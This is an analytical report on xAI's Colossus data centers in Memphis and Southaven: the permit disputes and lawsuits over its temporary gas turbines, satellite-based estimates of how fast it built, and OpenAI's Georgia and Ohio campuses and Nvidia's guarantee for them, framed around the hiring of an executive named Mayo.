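A computer model of how the exhaust spreads would help answer that. Federal law requires the applicant for a major source to do this modeling and show that the plant won't push air pollution past federal limits. Because the regulator exempted the temporary turbines, xAI could start them without it. According to the digest, Shelby County didn't require the modeling for its permit either, because it treated the 15 turbines as a minor source.

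### The dispute in Tennessee

xAI began installing turbines at the first Colossus site in June 2024 without an air permit. That August the Southern Environmental Law Center asked the county to act. Its requests for records on the turbines had produced nothing relevant, so the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Letter to SCHD re xAI operating without permits* (2024) estimates their emissions from a supplier's guarantee and from paperwork for a similar turbine elsewhere.

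The county issued its permit for 15 turbines on July 2, 2025, about two weeks after the NAACP gave notice that it might sue. The NAACP and a local group, Young, Gifted & Green, appealed the permit to the county's air pollution board. They argued that at least 22 turbines were already running without permits when the county issued it, so the county should have treated the site as an existing major source of pollution and required stricter controls.

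The board voted six to one in December to dismiss the appeal. xAI had said the unpermitted turbines were gone, and the board accepted that this made the dispute moot. It did not decide whether temporary turbines need permits. xAI had run turbines without a permit for about a year. By the end of the summer of 2025, it was powering the site with permitted turbines and the grid.

### The dispute in Mississippi

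The permanent plant in Southaven went through the normal permit process. Nobody spoke in favor at a public hearing in February 2026, according to the digest. The state's permit board unanimously approved the 41 turbines on March 10. The NAACP (2026) criticized that meeting for being held on an election day and nearly three hours from the affected neighborhoods. Opponents appealed, and Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* that the board upheld the permit after a two-day hearing in November. The board was reviewing its own decision, so this was not much of an independent check.

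The NAACP's lawsuit concerns the temporary turbines. Filed on April 14, 2026, in federal court in Mississippi against xAI and MZX Tech, it alleges that the companies:

- built and ran the plant without a state permit;
- built a major source of pollution without the required federal review and best available controls;
- failed to meet federal standards for formaldehyde.

The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, and to impose fines, which would go to the US Treasury.

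In May the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) asked for an emergency halt and said xAI had responded to its warnings by installing "six more massive turbines". The regulator's figure for that spring was 19, higher than even the company's opponents had reported. Southaven residents brought their own case in June, according to News From The States' *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*.

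At the end of July, SpaceXAI agreed with the regulator to remove all 69 temporary turbines. Campbell (2026), in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*, reported that this would take a year. The first three turbines were about to reach the 12-month limit in Whitlock's letter to Mayo. The schedule lets some units stay past their original deadlines, which seems inconsistent with an exemption that depended on removing them in time.

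### The Justice Department's intervention

In June the US Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. It argued that Mississippi was responsible for permitting and had decided xAI didn't need a permit (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). The department also argued that enforcing federal law is a matter for the executive branch, not private groups.

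The government also argued from national security, citing a sworn statement in which the Pentagon's chief AI officer called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) quotes the official's claim that Grok helped US forces strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Grok's military use may explain why the government cares about the power supply, but it doesn't affect whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit.

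Brown rejected the request on October 19. He ruled that the Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizens' lawsuit but not end it (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). Federal or state officials can block such a lawsuit only by bringing their own enforcement case and pursuing it diligently, and the EPA had not brought one. Brown also found the security argument irrelevant to the motion. The government had already gone to the appeals court, which refused to pause the case.

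Four days later, the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit, asking Brown to declare that the case can't proceed over the government's objection. Since Brown had just rejected much the same argument, the department is probably preparing for another appeal. The ruling against xAI's own motion to dismiss came on October 30.

The NAACP's case is going ahead, and the court has yet to decide whether xAI is liable or what it should pay. The request for an emergency halt was still pending in late October. xAI may argue, as it did in Memphis, that removing the turbines settles the matter. Their removal could make an order to switch them off pointless, but the fines for past operation would still be in dispute.

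### The arguments for and against the project

Supporters mostly make an economic case. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, wrote that a shutdown would cause "an immediate and substantial disruption to the State's economy", and the Associated Press put the cost of the Mississippi data center at $20 billion. That figure overstates the local benefit, since most of the money is spent on hardware made elsewhere. Tax revenue may matter more to local governments. Justin Pearson, who represents part of Memphis in the state legislature, acknowledged the tax money but said it was "not worth our lives".

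xAI has also paid for some infrastructure. It expected to spend about $24 million on a substation that the city's utility would take over, although the digest reports that it would recover the cost through a monthly allowance. In Southaven there is a $7 million sound wall.

xAI said its permitted Memphis plant would be "the lowest emitting of its kind in the country". The claim is hard to check, but the permit requires far lower emissions than the NAACP estimated for the uncontrolled turbines. That is a good argument for the permanent plant in Memphis but a weak one for the temporary turbines in Southaven, where the largest units lacked the same controls.

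Residents have complained about the noise. Gaffney interviewed a woman in a nearby neighborhood who said it kept her children awake and didn't believe her family could afford to move. An NAACP member who lives less than a mile from the turbines wears earplugs at night. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, says the plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

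Residents also argue that companies repeatedly put polluting industry near Black neighborhoods. The first Colossus site is beside Boxtown, a historically Black community in an industrial part of Memphis with an oil refinery nearby. In the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The Promise of “The Peace of Plenty”*, a South Memphis activist calls the pattern "digital redlining." Stanciuc reports that about 94% of the *Tennessee* residents within five miles of the Southaven plant are Black, while the NAACP's figure for Southaven as a whole is 39%. People on both sides of the state line breathe the exhaust, but only Mississippi's regulators had a say over the turbines.

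The secrecy also strengthened opposition. Activists had expected the first data center to run on the city's grid, and according to the digest, Memphis council members repeatedly learned of xAI's plans from the press. xAI would probably have faced opposition anyway, but it lost the chance to explain the turbines before people found them on satellite images.

### Mayo's own part

The NAACP's lawsuit mentions Mayo, who is not a defendant, because the lawyers want to hold xAI responsible as well as MZX Tech, the subsidiary that owns the plant. They allege that a senior xAI employee made the decisions about environmental compliance in Southaven and cite Mayo's emails as the example. MZX Tech's finance chief had authorized Mayo to sign air pollution documents, and correspondence about a stormwater permit identified him as "a responsible corporate officer" of the subsidiary.

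Those records tie Mayo closely to the request that opened the way for the temporary turbines, but they don't establish that the strategy was his idea. xAI had been running turbines in Memphis for a year by then, and a decision of that size may well have come from Musk. After July 2025, Trinity Consultants did most of the reporting to the regulator about what was on the site. The published correspondence doesn't connect Mayo to the choice of 27 turbines or to the later increase to 69.

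Mayo's email of July 25 is the most revealing document for a new employer. Within a week of his sending it, xAI had a written exemption and its first turbines on the site. That is very fast, but it required a cooperative regulator and an employer willing to take the legal risk, and OpenAI can't count on either in another state.

The lawsuit also helps narrow down when Mayo left xAI. The NAACP addressed its February 2026 notice to him as manager of MZX Tech, and its April complaint described him in the present tense as xAI's vice president of operations. The lawyers may have been relying on records from 2025, but the simplest reading is that Mayo stayed through the SpaceX merger and left between April and July.

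## What measurements show about how fast xAI built

xAI's reputation for speed rests largely on its claim to have built the first Colossus data center in 122 days. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called that timeline "superhuman", according to Yahoo Finance's *SpaceX shares higher as data center overhaul, budding UK defense deal*. Researchers outside the company have since dated the main steps from satellite images, so it is possible to check the claim and compare Colossus with other large sites.

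### The 122 days

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* dates the start of construction to April 24, 2024, when a new road appeared at the old Electrolux factory. It puts the site at the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs on August 11 and 100,000 on September 2. By that count, xAI took 131 days, close to the 122 it claimed. News reports of the claim don't give the first or last day, but xAI may have counted from May 3, which is 122 days before September 2 and nine days after Epoch AI's start date.

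It is less certain that all 100,000 GPUs were working at full power on September 2. Epoch AI estimates that they needed 139 megawatts, excluding cooling, and the existing substation could supply only 50. The rest had to come from temporary generators, and there is no public measurement of how much they delivered that day.

xAI has also said that it doubled the system in about 92 more days, to around 200,000 GPUs, as Data Center Frontier reported. That would mean early December 2024. Epoch AI doesn't count 200,000 until February 17, 2025, which is 168 days after the first 100,000. On that date xAI reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. The two sides may be using different finish lines, since GPUs can sit in their racks for weeks before anyone runs a job on them. Epoch AI warns that some companies call a site operational when it first draws power, and others when the computers come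 online.

### What the factory and the temporary power saved

Starting with an existing factory probably saved xAI more time than anything else. At OpenAI's first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe started with bare land. According to the dates in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, 483 days passed between land clearing and the first working building, compared with the 131 days xAI needed in Memphis.

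Having a building already could explain roughly 70% to 95% of that gap. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days from a finished roof to a working data center, to fit out the interior, install the racks and connect the network. Abilene's fourth building took at least 239 days. If Crusoe had started with a finished shell and worked at either pace, it would have saved between 244 and 333 days. This is only a rough range, because builders usually start on power and cooling while the walls are still going up.

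xAI's team can still take some credit. It fitted out the factory in less than Epoch AI's standard 150 days, and it also had to bring in cooling and most of the power in that time.

The temporary power also made a large difference. At Epoch AI's figure of about 1.4 kilowatts per GPU, 50 megawatts would have run at most 36,000 GPUs. Epoch AI's images show a second substation almost connected in March 2025, and Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2* cites a utility document showing that the site was drawing 150 megawatts from the grid by May. Most of the first 100,000 GPUs would therefore have waited six to eight months without the generators that caused the permit dispute. Cleanview compares xAI's four months with waits of more than five years for a grid connection in places such as Virginia. That comparison makes the time saved in Memphis look much larger than it was.

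### How outsiders estimate the size of a site

Nobody can count GPUs from orbit, so researchers count cooling equipment instead. Most large AI data centers have rows of cooling units outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its staff identify the type of unit, count the fans and measure their diameter, then use the specifications of hundreds of commercial products to estimate how much heat each unit can remove. The calculation is:

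IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity used by the computers and network, excluding cooling and lighting. The cooling overhead is an allowance for heat from other equipment in the building.

The research firm SemiAnalysis uses a similar method. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted 119 chillers at xAI's second Memphis site on August 22, 2025, and estimated that they provided about 200 megawatts of cooling, or 1.7 megawatts each. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers there on September 8 and also estimated about 200 megawatts.

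Other evidence helps check the result. Air permits list the generators a company plans to install, though plans change. Thermal images, like those opponents took of the Southaven turbines, can show which equipment is running. When researchers know how many chips a site has, they can estimate its power use without looking at the cooling. They multiply the number of chips by the power each one needs in its server, then add 14% for networking and other equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more, but companies seldom publish the numbers.

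Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 350 megawatts, the real figure is probably between 250 and 490. Mistaking one kind of equipment for another can cause a much bigger error. Epoch AI once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data center in Wisconsin because it applied its cooling tower model to a different type of cooler. Its dates are also approximate because sharp images of a site are often months apart.

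The power and chip counts for the first Colossus site can be checked against each other. Ontiveros and colleagues put the site at about 300 megawatts, with roughly 200,000 H100 and H200 GPUs and 30,000 newer ones, which is about 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. Nvidia rates the H100 chip at up to 0.7 kilowatts, and the rest of the power goes to the other parts of the server and the network.

The 300 megawatts most likely refers to IT power alone, not to the planned grid supply, which is also 300 megawatts. If the figure also had to cover cooling, at the ratio Epoch AI usually assumes for a company like xAI, only about 0.9 kilowatts per GPU would be left for the computers, which is too little for these servers at full load. Epoch AI's own estimate of 340 megawatts works out to 1.5 kilowatts per GPU.

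### Colossus 2 and Southaven

xAI bought the warehouse that became Colossus 2 on March 7, 2025, according to Ontiveros and colleagues, who wrote that it did in six months what had taken OpenAI and its partners 15 at Abilene. But they were measuring the time it took to install 200 megawatts of cooling, not to get computers running. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has land clearing beginning on February 28 and the first group of GPUs in operation by October 19. That is 233 days, or nearly eight months.

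The company's own numbers come mainly from a filing, quoted by Epoch AI, that SpaceX made before it sold shares to the public in June 2026. The table lists them beside what outsiders could check. The dates come from Epoch AI, except the date of Musk's announcement.

| Date | Company statement about Colossus 2 | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | First cluster of about 110,000 GPUs, 210 MW | About 200 MW of cooling in September |
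| January 2026 | Musk announces 1 GW | About 350 MW of cooling |
| April 2026 | Second cluster of 110,000 GPUs, 220 MW | Cooling consistent with the company's figure |
| June 2026 | At least 220,000 more GPUs, over 400 MW | Cooling for about 850 MW, generators for about 900 MW |

Epoch AI's headline estimates for these dates, excluding January, are 239, 490 and 946 megawatts. They depend on SpaceX's filing, since each is the GPU server power implied by the filing, multiplied by 1.14 to account for other equipment. Epoch AI took the dates from satellite images, which it also used to check whether the cooling and generators could support what SpaceX described, and found that by June they could.

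Musk's January 2026 announcement that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt is the clear exception. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported Epoch AI's finding that the site had only 350 megawatts of cooling. Even if that figure was too low by a factor of 1.4, the site couldn't have cooled a gigawatt. The 495 megawatts of turbines then in Southaven couldn't have supplied a gigawatt either. Musk may have been describing the planned size. Colossus 2 came close to a gigawatt about five months later.

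The warehouse xAI bought in Southaven also seems to have opened a little late. Mississippi officials expected it to begin operating in February 2026. In Epoch AI's April images, crews were only starting on a cooling array for Colossus 2's second building, which is probably the Southaven warehouse. A large increase in capacity by mid-June suggests it started up between April and then. That was still quick, since xAI had owned the building for only about half a year.

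Totals for Colossus as a whole vary. Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10* gives roughly 770,000 GPUs and 1 gigawatt for September 2026. The GPU figure appears to add the first site's 220,000 to the 550,000 that xAI advertised for Colossus 2. But the phases in SpaceX's filing add up to 440,000 for Colossus 2, so about 670,000 is the better-supported total for mid-June. The power figures are closer together. IT之家's *消息称SpaceX数据中心出现工程、稳定性问题，马斯克调整建设团队* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, says SpaceX had 1.4 gigawatts in operation by June. Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites add up to 1.3 gigawatts.

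### Abilene and New Carlisle

A fair comparison of build times needs the same start and end points for every site. Epoch AI counts from the first sign of land clearing or construction to the first evidence that a building is in operation. The table uses this method for the two Colossus sites, Abilene, and a data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon built for Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude. The New Carlisle dates are from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. For Colossus 1, the table uses the 100,000-GPU mark as the end point, although by a strict reading of Epoch AI's definition the site was already operating on August 11, after 109 days.

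| Site | Work starts | First stage running | Days | IT power at that stage | Days to more than 800 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | April 24, 2024 | September 2, 2024 | 131 | 139 MW | Not reached |
| Colossus 2 | February 28, 2025 | October 19, 2025 | 233 | 239 MW | 472 |
| Abilene | May 31, 2024 | September 26, 2025 | 483 | 103 MW | 884 |
| New Carlisle | February 9, 2024 | June 23, 2025 | 500 | 398 MW | 773 |

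xAI was faster on every measure, but its lead depends on which one we choose. Colossus 2 reached its first stage in half the time Abilene took, with more than twice the power. New Carlisle looks slowest, yet its first stage was so large that Amazon averaged 0.8 megawatts a day, not far behind the 1.0 at Colossus 2. Abilene's first building averaged 0.2.

The last column best shows how fast a company can build at the scale OpenAI wants. By that measure, xAI was 1.6 times as fast as Amazon and 1.9 times as fast as OpenAI's partners. That is a big advantage, but much smaller than the difference between 122 days and several years. The final date for Abilene is an estimate based on the pace of its earlier buildings, so xAI's actual lead over OpenAI's partners could be somewhat larger or smaller.

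Amazon and Crusoe also had to construct their buildings, while xAI moved into existing warehouses for the first two stages of Colossus 2. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene 12 months after vertical construction began, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. The next two buildings fell behind schedule.

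Amazon's New Carlisle data center, which runs on grid power, suggests that generating power on site isn't always the fastest way to reach a gigawatt. It passed Colossus 1 as the largest known AI data center in June 2025, according to Epoch AI. Cleanview estimates that its total power passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, slightly before Colossus 2 did. But Amazon had started a year earlier than xAI, and a grid connection that large isn't available everywhere.

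### What a month is worth

GPU rental prices give a rough value for finishing early. Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* reports that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs in the Colossus data centers. That is about $3,850 per GPU each month, or $5.27 an hour.

At that price, having 100,000 GPUs one month earlier is worth:

100,000 GPUs × 730 hours × $5.27 ≈ $385 million

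This is revenue before SpaceX pays for electricity and staff. The deal probably also covers newer GPUs that are priced higher than the H100s xAI installed in 2024. Even at half the price, the month would be worth over $190 million. xAI had almost no outside customers for its computing in 2024, so it benefited by starting Grok's training runs earlier.

### What came to light in 2026

Some drawbacks of building this way became public only after SpaceX took over. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had trouble with mismatched chips and slow connections when it tried to link the first site to its other data centers. SpaceX then rented the site out.

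In September The Information published two reports on the team that builds the data centers. The first, *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out*, said Musk had replaced several of the team's leaders with executives from the rocket and satellite businesses. The change followed "some civil engineering concerns", though the public summaries don't describe a specific defect. According to IT之家, SpaceX borrowed an engineer from Neuralink, Musk's brain-implant company, to help with civil engineering and was advertising for more.

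According to IT之家's summary, four people told The Information that some facilities had run for months without backup cooling or power, and two said the leadership change was connected to engineering and reliability problems.

The second report was The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*. 杨 gives a detailed account of it in Chinese in *SpaceX全面调整AI数据中心建设模式*. 杨 dates the leadership change to late June, when Wesley Salandro, who had run production of SpaceX's Falcon and Dragon rockets, replaced Dan Rowland. Rowland left soon afterwards. Drecksler (2026) reports in *SpaceX replaces AI data center leaders with rocket executives* that Jake Palmer, who ran physical infrastructure, left in late July.

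杨 also describes how xAI had worked until then. It brought in thousands of contractors, and crews laid cooling pipes, electrical wiring and network cables in the same area at the same time. Staff could buy equipment with little oversight, so the parts didn't always match. The first two data centers opened with a fraction of the backup equipment that large cloud companies install, so one failed component could stop a whole cluster. Early outages forced AI researchers to put projects aside for hours, and some lost part of a training run.

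These accounts come from unnamed people, but satellite images support part of them. xAI spent late 2025 replacing the first site's original chillers with cooling towers, and Epoch AI estimates that capacity fell by about a fifth for several weeks. So xAI was still doing major cooling work a year after the 122 days ended. At New Carlisle, by contrast, Epoch AI waited for backup generators to look complete before it counted several buildings as operational. Some of xAI's lead therefore came from postponing work that Amazon did before opening.

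That may have been a sensible choice. At the rental price above, a one-day outage of 100,000 GPUs costs about $13 million, while delaying the opening by a month to install backup systems costs $385 million. Waiting would be cheaper only if outages added up to more than 30 days. The argument is weaker now that SpaceX has paying tenants, who may leave if the service is unreliable. Anthropic can end its contract on 90 days' notice after the first three months.

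In early September, construction work affected a power line in Memphis and caused an outage. Some Grok models went offline, and the outage also affected Anthropic and Google, which rent capacity there. Salandro had taken over more than two months earlier, although the new team had inherited the site.

Salandro's team is adding backup power and cooling, testing more thoroughly before data centers open and relying less on temporary equipment. It has also added a layer of managers and given staff less freedom to buy equipment and make decisions on site. More than 300 engineers from the rocket and Starlink satellite businesses have joined the data center projects on rotations of six to eight weeks. These changes could slow construction, and IT之家 reports that SpaceX has repeatedly postponed new data centers outside Memphis. In July, Reuters' *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information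 reports* (2026) had described preparations for at least one large site in Texas.

Measurements so far don't show a general slowdown. Epoch AI's latest ranking puts Colossus 2 at 1,246 megawatts, the most of any known AI data center. That is 300 megawatts more than in mid-June, and the site is still growing by about 2 megawatts a day, its earlier average. Knuhtsen, Ontiveros and Patel (2026), in *Elon Is Doing It Again*, report that SpaceX had 3.6 gigawatts under construction in early November, including one building in Memphis that it was finishing in about five months. SemiAnalysis, which published the report, has been enthusiastic about Colossus from the beginning, and a finished building may not yet have computers running in it. The old team started some of these projects, so the new method could still slow construction in 2027.

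### How much credit belongs to one manager

杨 describes Mayo as a site construction manager and lists him among the people who left in the weeks after the June change, but doesn't say why he left. That description suggests a narrower job than "vice president of operations." Rowland led infrastructure engineering and for a time reported directly to Musk. Besides Palmer, other people were in charge of purchasing, safety and finance.

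Most of the 352-day gap between Colossus 1 and Abilene came from xAI's use of an existing factory, and temporary generators spared xAI a long wait for grid power. Mayo helped get that kind of power approved in Southaven, but Musk's willingness to pay for it and accept the legal risk mattered more. xAI's remaining advantage was a fast fit-out, which saved between three weeks and three and a half months compared with Epoch AI's standard allowance and Abilene's fourth building. Mayo shared the credit for that with several other managers and thousands of contractors.

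xAI repeated its fast pace at Colossus 2, so the first build wasn't just luck. But SpaceX has kept adding capacity since Mayo, Rowland and Palmer left, which suggests that much of the speed came from the company's money, its suppliers and its tolerance for risk. Mayo's own contribution to the first site was more likely days or weeks than months. At the rental price Anthropic pays, a single week is worth nearly $90 million for every 100,000 GPUs, so OpenAI could be right to want him even if most of xAI's speed had other causes.

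## What announcements and filings show about the work at OpenAI

OpenAI announced two very large data center campuses in the summer it hired Mayo, one near Savannah, Georgia, on July 22, 2026, and one in southern Ohio on August 17. Neither announcement mentions Mayo, but together with Nvidia's securities filings they are the best evidence of what OpenAI has promised to get built and how much of that work a head of build and delivery can influence.

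### From Stargate to cloud rental and back

Fourteen months after announcing Stargate in January 2025, OpenAI turned to renting cloud computing capacity, The Information reported. By July 2026 it had also scaled back projects in Britain and Norway, according to *OpenAI拟投资逾300亿美元建设佐治亚州AI数据中心园区 加码全球算力布局* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. It then moved back towards building and leasing whole facilities, with the Georgia project in July and a 20-year lease in Ohio in August.

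The plans overlapped, though they look like two reversals in under two years. According to *OpenAI in Georgia* (Van Brimmer, 2026), the Georgia county began allowing data centers in late 2024, about a year before OpenAI first made contact. So OpenAI was probably looking at the Georgia site by the end of 2025, months before it reportedly chose to rent rather than build. The March decision may have been mostly about the next two years, because cloud companies can supply servers now, while neither Georgia nor Ohio will supply any computing before 2028.

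Katti said OpenAI was leading the Georgia design because it had learned, over two or three generations of AI data centers, how to build them more cheaply and quickly. 金融界 reports that the company wants one standard design for its sites and plans to publish it, much as Meta did with its Open Compute Project in 2011. xAI also saved time by repeating one design, so Mayo's experience is relevant.

### Abilene, Georgia and Ohio

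At the first Stargate campus, in Abilene, Texas, OpenAI is several companies removed from the construction crews. Crusoe developed the site in a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle leases the buildings and uses them to supply computing to OpenAI. In July OpenAI wrote that Abilene was "operating at scale", and in August The Next Web described it as still under construction. The eight buildings open one after another, so these descriptions can both be accurate.

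OpenAI has much more control in Georgia. Its *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026) describes a data center that the company is designing and developing, and that the utility Georgia Power is to supply with 3.2 gigawatts in phases between 2028 and 2032. w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) contrasts this with leasing from an outside operator.

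OpenAI may not build the campus entirely on its own, however. Katti said in July that OpenAI was looking for partners to help finance and construct it, and OpenAI listed the design, financing and operating model among the matters it still had to settle. A partner could end up owning buildings that OpenAI designed. The layout has also changed. The first state filing proposed four buildings totaling 4.4 million square feet, according to Van Brimmer's *Tech giant OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia* (2026). The site plan in the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026) has six data center buildings.

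In Ohio, OpenAI is leasing a campus from SB Energy, a developer owned by SoftBank. SB Energy will build, own and operate the campus, which occupies a former uranium enrichment plant and the land around it. OpenAI has also invested in SB Energy and owns a small stake in it. The lease covers about 8 gigawatts of IT power, which will require at least 10 gigawatts of new generation, according to NVIDIA (2026).

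SB Energy had not settled how to pay for all this when it signed the deal. According to people with knowledge of the plans, the money would come from loans, possibly bonds, and equity, which might include a public sale of SB Energy shares (Rooprai and Bautzer, 2026, *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*).

| | Abilene, Texas | Effingham County, Georgia | Pike County, Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
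| OpenAI's role | Uses computing supplied by Oracle | Leads design and development | Tenant for 20 years |
| Owner | Crusoe and its investors | Not settled | SB Energy |
| Builder | Crusoe | OpenAI with partners it was seeking in July | SB Energy |
| Financing | Joint venture with Blue Owl, plus bank loans | Not settled | Equity and debt, with Nvidia's guarantee |
| Power | On-site gas and the Texas grid | Georgia Power | AEP Ohio's grid, then mostly new gas plants |
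| Planned capacity | About 1.2 GW | 3.2 GW, including cooling | About 8 GW of IT power |
| Stated dates | In use since September 2025 | 2028 to 2032 | 2028 to 2032 |
| Latest status | Running, with construction continuing in August 2026 | County approved a preliminary site plan on November 17, 2026 | Federal agencies aim to finish key reviews in late December 2026 |

### What Nvidia has guaranteed

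Nvidia disclosed its Ohio guarantee in a Form 8-K, the report that a listed American company must file when it takes on a major obligation. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, compares it with a car lease, where someone promises that the car will still be worth a certain amount if the driver gives it back. In Ohio it would work like this:

1. OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying its rent.
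2. SB Energy looks for another tenant at the same price and, if it can't find one, tries to sell.
3. If SB Energy recovers less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia pays the difference, up to $105 billion in total.
4. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia has paid.

If the guaranteed minimum for one building were $10 billion and a new lease recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would pay SB Energy the $3 billion difference and then claim it from OpenAI. But if OpenAI were insolvent, Nvidia would be one creditor among many and might get little back. Nvidia therefore carries much of the risk of OpenAI's insolvency, while SB Energy and its lenders bear any loss beyond the guarantee.

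Constantin, citing Axios, described this as a guarantee of OpenAI's lease and power payments, but Dina wrote that it covers the value of the buildings, not the rent. The contract seems to combine the two. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap for 4.25 GW Ohio Data Center*, the guaranteed minimum includes power and transmission costs as well as the data centers. Dina is still right on the main point, because Nvidia doesn't simply take over OpenAI's monthly bills.

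The guarantee covers only the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia can choose whether to extend it to the rest. *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies were discussing $250 billion for the whole campus in July. Most of the drop to $105 billion comes from covering only about half the site. The July figure works out to about $133 billion for that half, so Nvidia also cut its exposure per gigawatt by about a fifth. Even so, $105 billion is 30 times the $3.5 billion maximum exposure that Nvidia reports for its data center lease guarantees to other partners, according to Jon Peddie Research.

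In return, Nvidia becomes the only supplier of AI chips for the site. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring in as much as $200 billion in revenue. Critics call such deals circular because Nvidia supports the customers who buy its chips, which Huang denies. Universal Asset Owners' *NVIDIA capped it at $105bn. The power is 92% gas* (2026) objects more specifically that the risks are linked. If OpenAI failed, demand for AI computing would probably be weak, so SB Energy would struggle to find a new tenant just as Nvidia's sales were falling. But a finished campus with its own power supply would be worth something to almost any large AI company.

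The guarantee does not protect against late construction. Each part takes effect only when a data center is ready for service, and Nvidia expects the first to do so in its fiscal year 2029, which starts in early 2028. It ends after 20 years, or sooner if OpenAI ends the lease or earns a satisfactory credit rating. OpenAI (2026) wrote that it will pay rent only as SB Energy completes the capacity, so a delay would cost SB Energy money and mainly set back OpenAI's schedule.

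### Who controls each step in Ohio

SB Energy assembles the land, part of it private and part controlled by the US Department of Energy. The Army Corps of Engineers leads the federal permitting under FAST-41, a programme that coordinates agencies and publishes their deadlines but doesn't waive any environmental law. Ohio has its own requirements, and Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* reports that in July the state's environmental agency found a water-quality application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands and endangered species. OpenAI can do little in this process except supply design details on time.

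The utility AEP Ohio handles the grid connection. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts, due in 2028, to rely largely on existing AEP equipment. Beyond that, the campus needs a new 765-kilovolt transmission line about 50 miles long. Utilities use that voltage to move power between regions. AEP has chosen a preferred route, but the Ohio Power Siting Board still has to approve it. SB Energy is to pay for the grid work, which will cost at least $4.2 billion.

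Most of the electricity will come from gas. SB Energy and SoftBank plan at least 9.2 gigawatts of gas plants, funded partly by $33.3 billion of Japanese money under a trade agreement. So far the developer is seeking the siting board's approval for a first plant of about 2 gigawatts. If the board approves it, the developer hopes to start construction in early 2027 and operation, in phases, from the third quarter of 2028.

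SB Energy also runs the construction. ConstructConnect reported that work on the first 800 megawatts would start in 2026. SB Energy has agreed with the building trades unions that their members will do the work. Data Center Frontier expects labor to become almost as big a problem as power, because a rural county has few of the electricians, pipefitters and commissioning specialists that the campus needs.

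OpenAI has the most influence at the beginning and end of a project. It works with Nvidia on design, testing and commissioning, and as the tenant it probably decides whether a finished hall meets its requirements. Mayo could help by settling specifications early and refusing late changes, by timing server deliveries to match each hall's completion, and by finding faults before they delay a handover. At the rough figure of $500 million a month per gigawatt for idle hardware, chips for the first 800 megawatts would lose about $400 million in value for every month they sat idle because the building wasn't ready.

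Mayo can probably make the most difference in Ohio in the first phase, because it doesn't depend on the new transmission line or most of the gas plants. Later phases do, and skill in construction won't make the siting board decide faster.

### How much faster Georgia could go

Mayo has more freedom in Georgia, because OpenAI controls the design and chooses its construction partners. According to Van Brimmer, OpenAI will cut the campus's power consumption by up to 1 gigawatt, nearly a third of its supply, when demand on the grid peaks. This promise is unusual, and the design has to allow for it. OpenAI could pause work on some of the GPUs or install batteries or generators, and the choice affects the electrical layout from the start.

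But Georgia Power controls the electricity. If construction began in January 2027 and took 483 days, as Abilene's first building did, the first Georgia building would be ready around the end of April 2028. Mayo's team might finish months earlier and still have to wait for power. xAI dealt with that problem by using temporary turbines. OpenAI could do the same, but it has promised an annual independent audit of its commitments and already faces lawsuits over the site, so turbines would create serious legal and political problems.

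### Local opposition

OpenAI required local officials in Georgia to sign nondisclosure agreements while it compared sites. Brandt Herndon, who heads the county's industrial development authority, estimated that 75% of his projects involve such agreements, so the requirement wasn't unusual. But the zoning already allowed data centers, so the county also didn't need to hold a rezoning vote. Residents found out about the project on July 22, and more than 100 people protested outside OpenAI's open house the next day.

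The county manager, Tim Callanan, argued that public discussion was unnecessary because the county's industrial zoning rules were already tough. That is only a partial answer, since people can reasonably want a say in a project this large even if the rules would protect them from the worst of it. Some residents also pointed out that the agreements didn't stop officials from discussing data centers in general.

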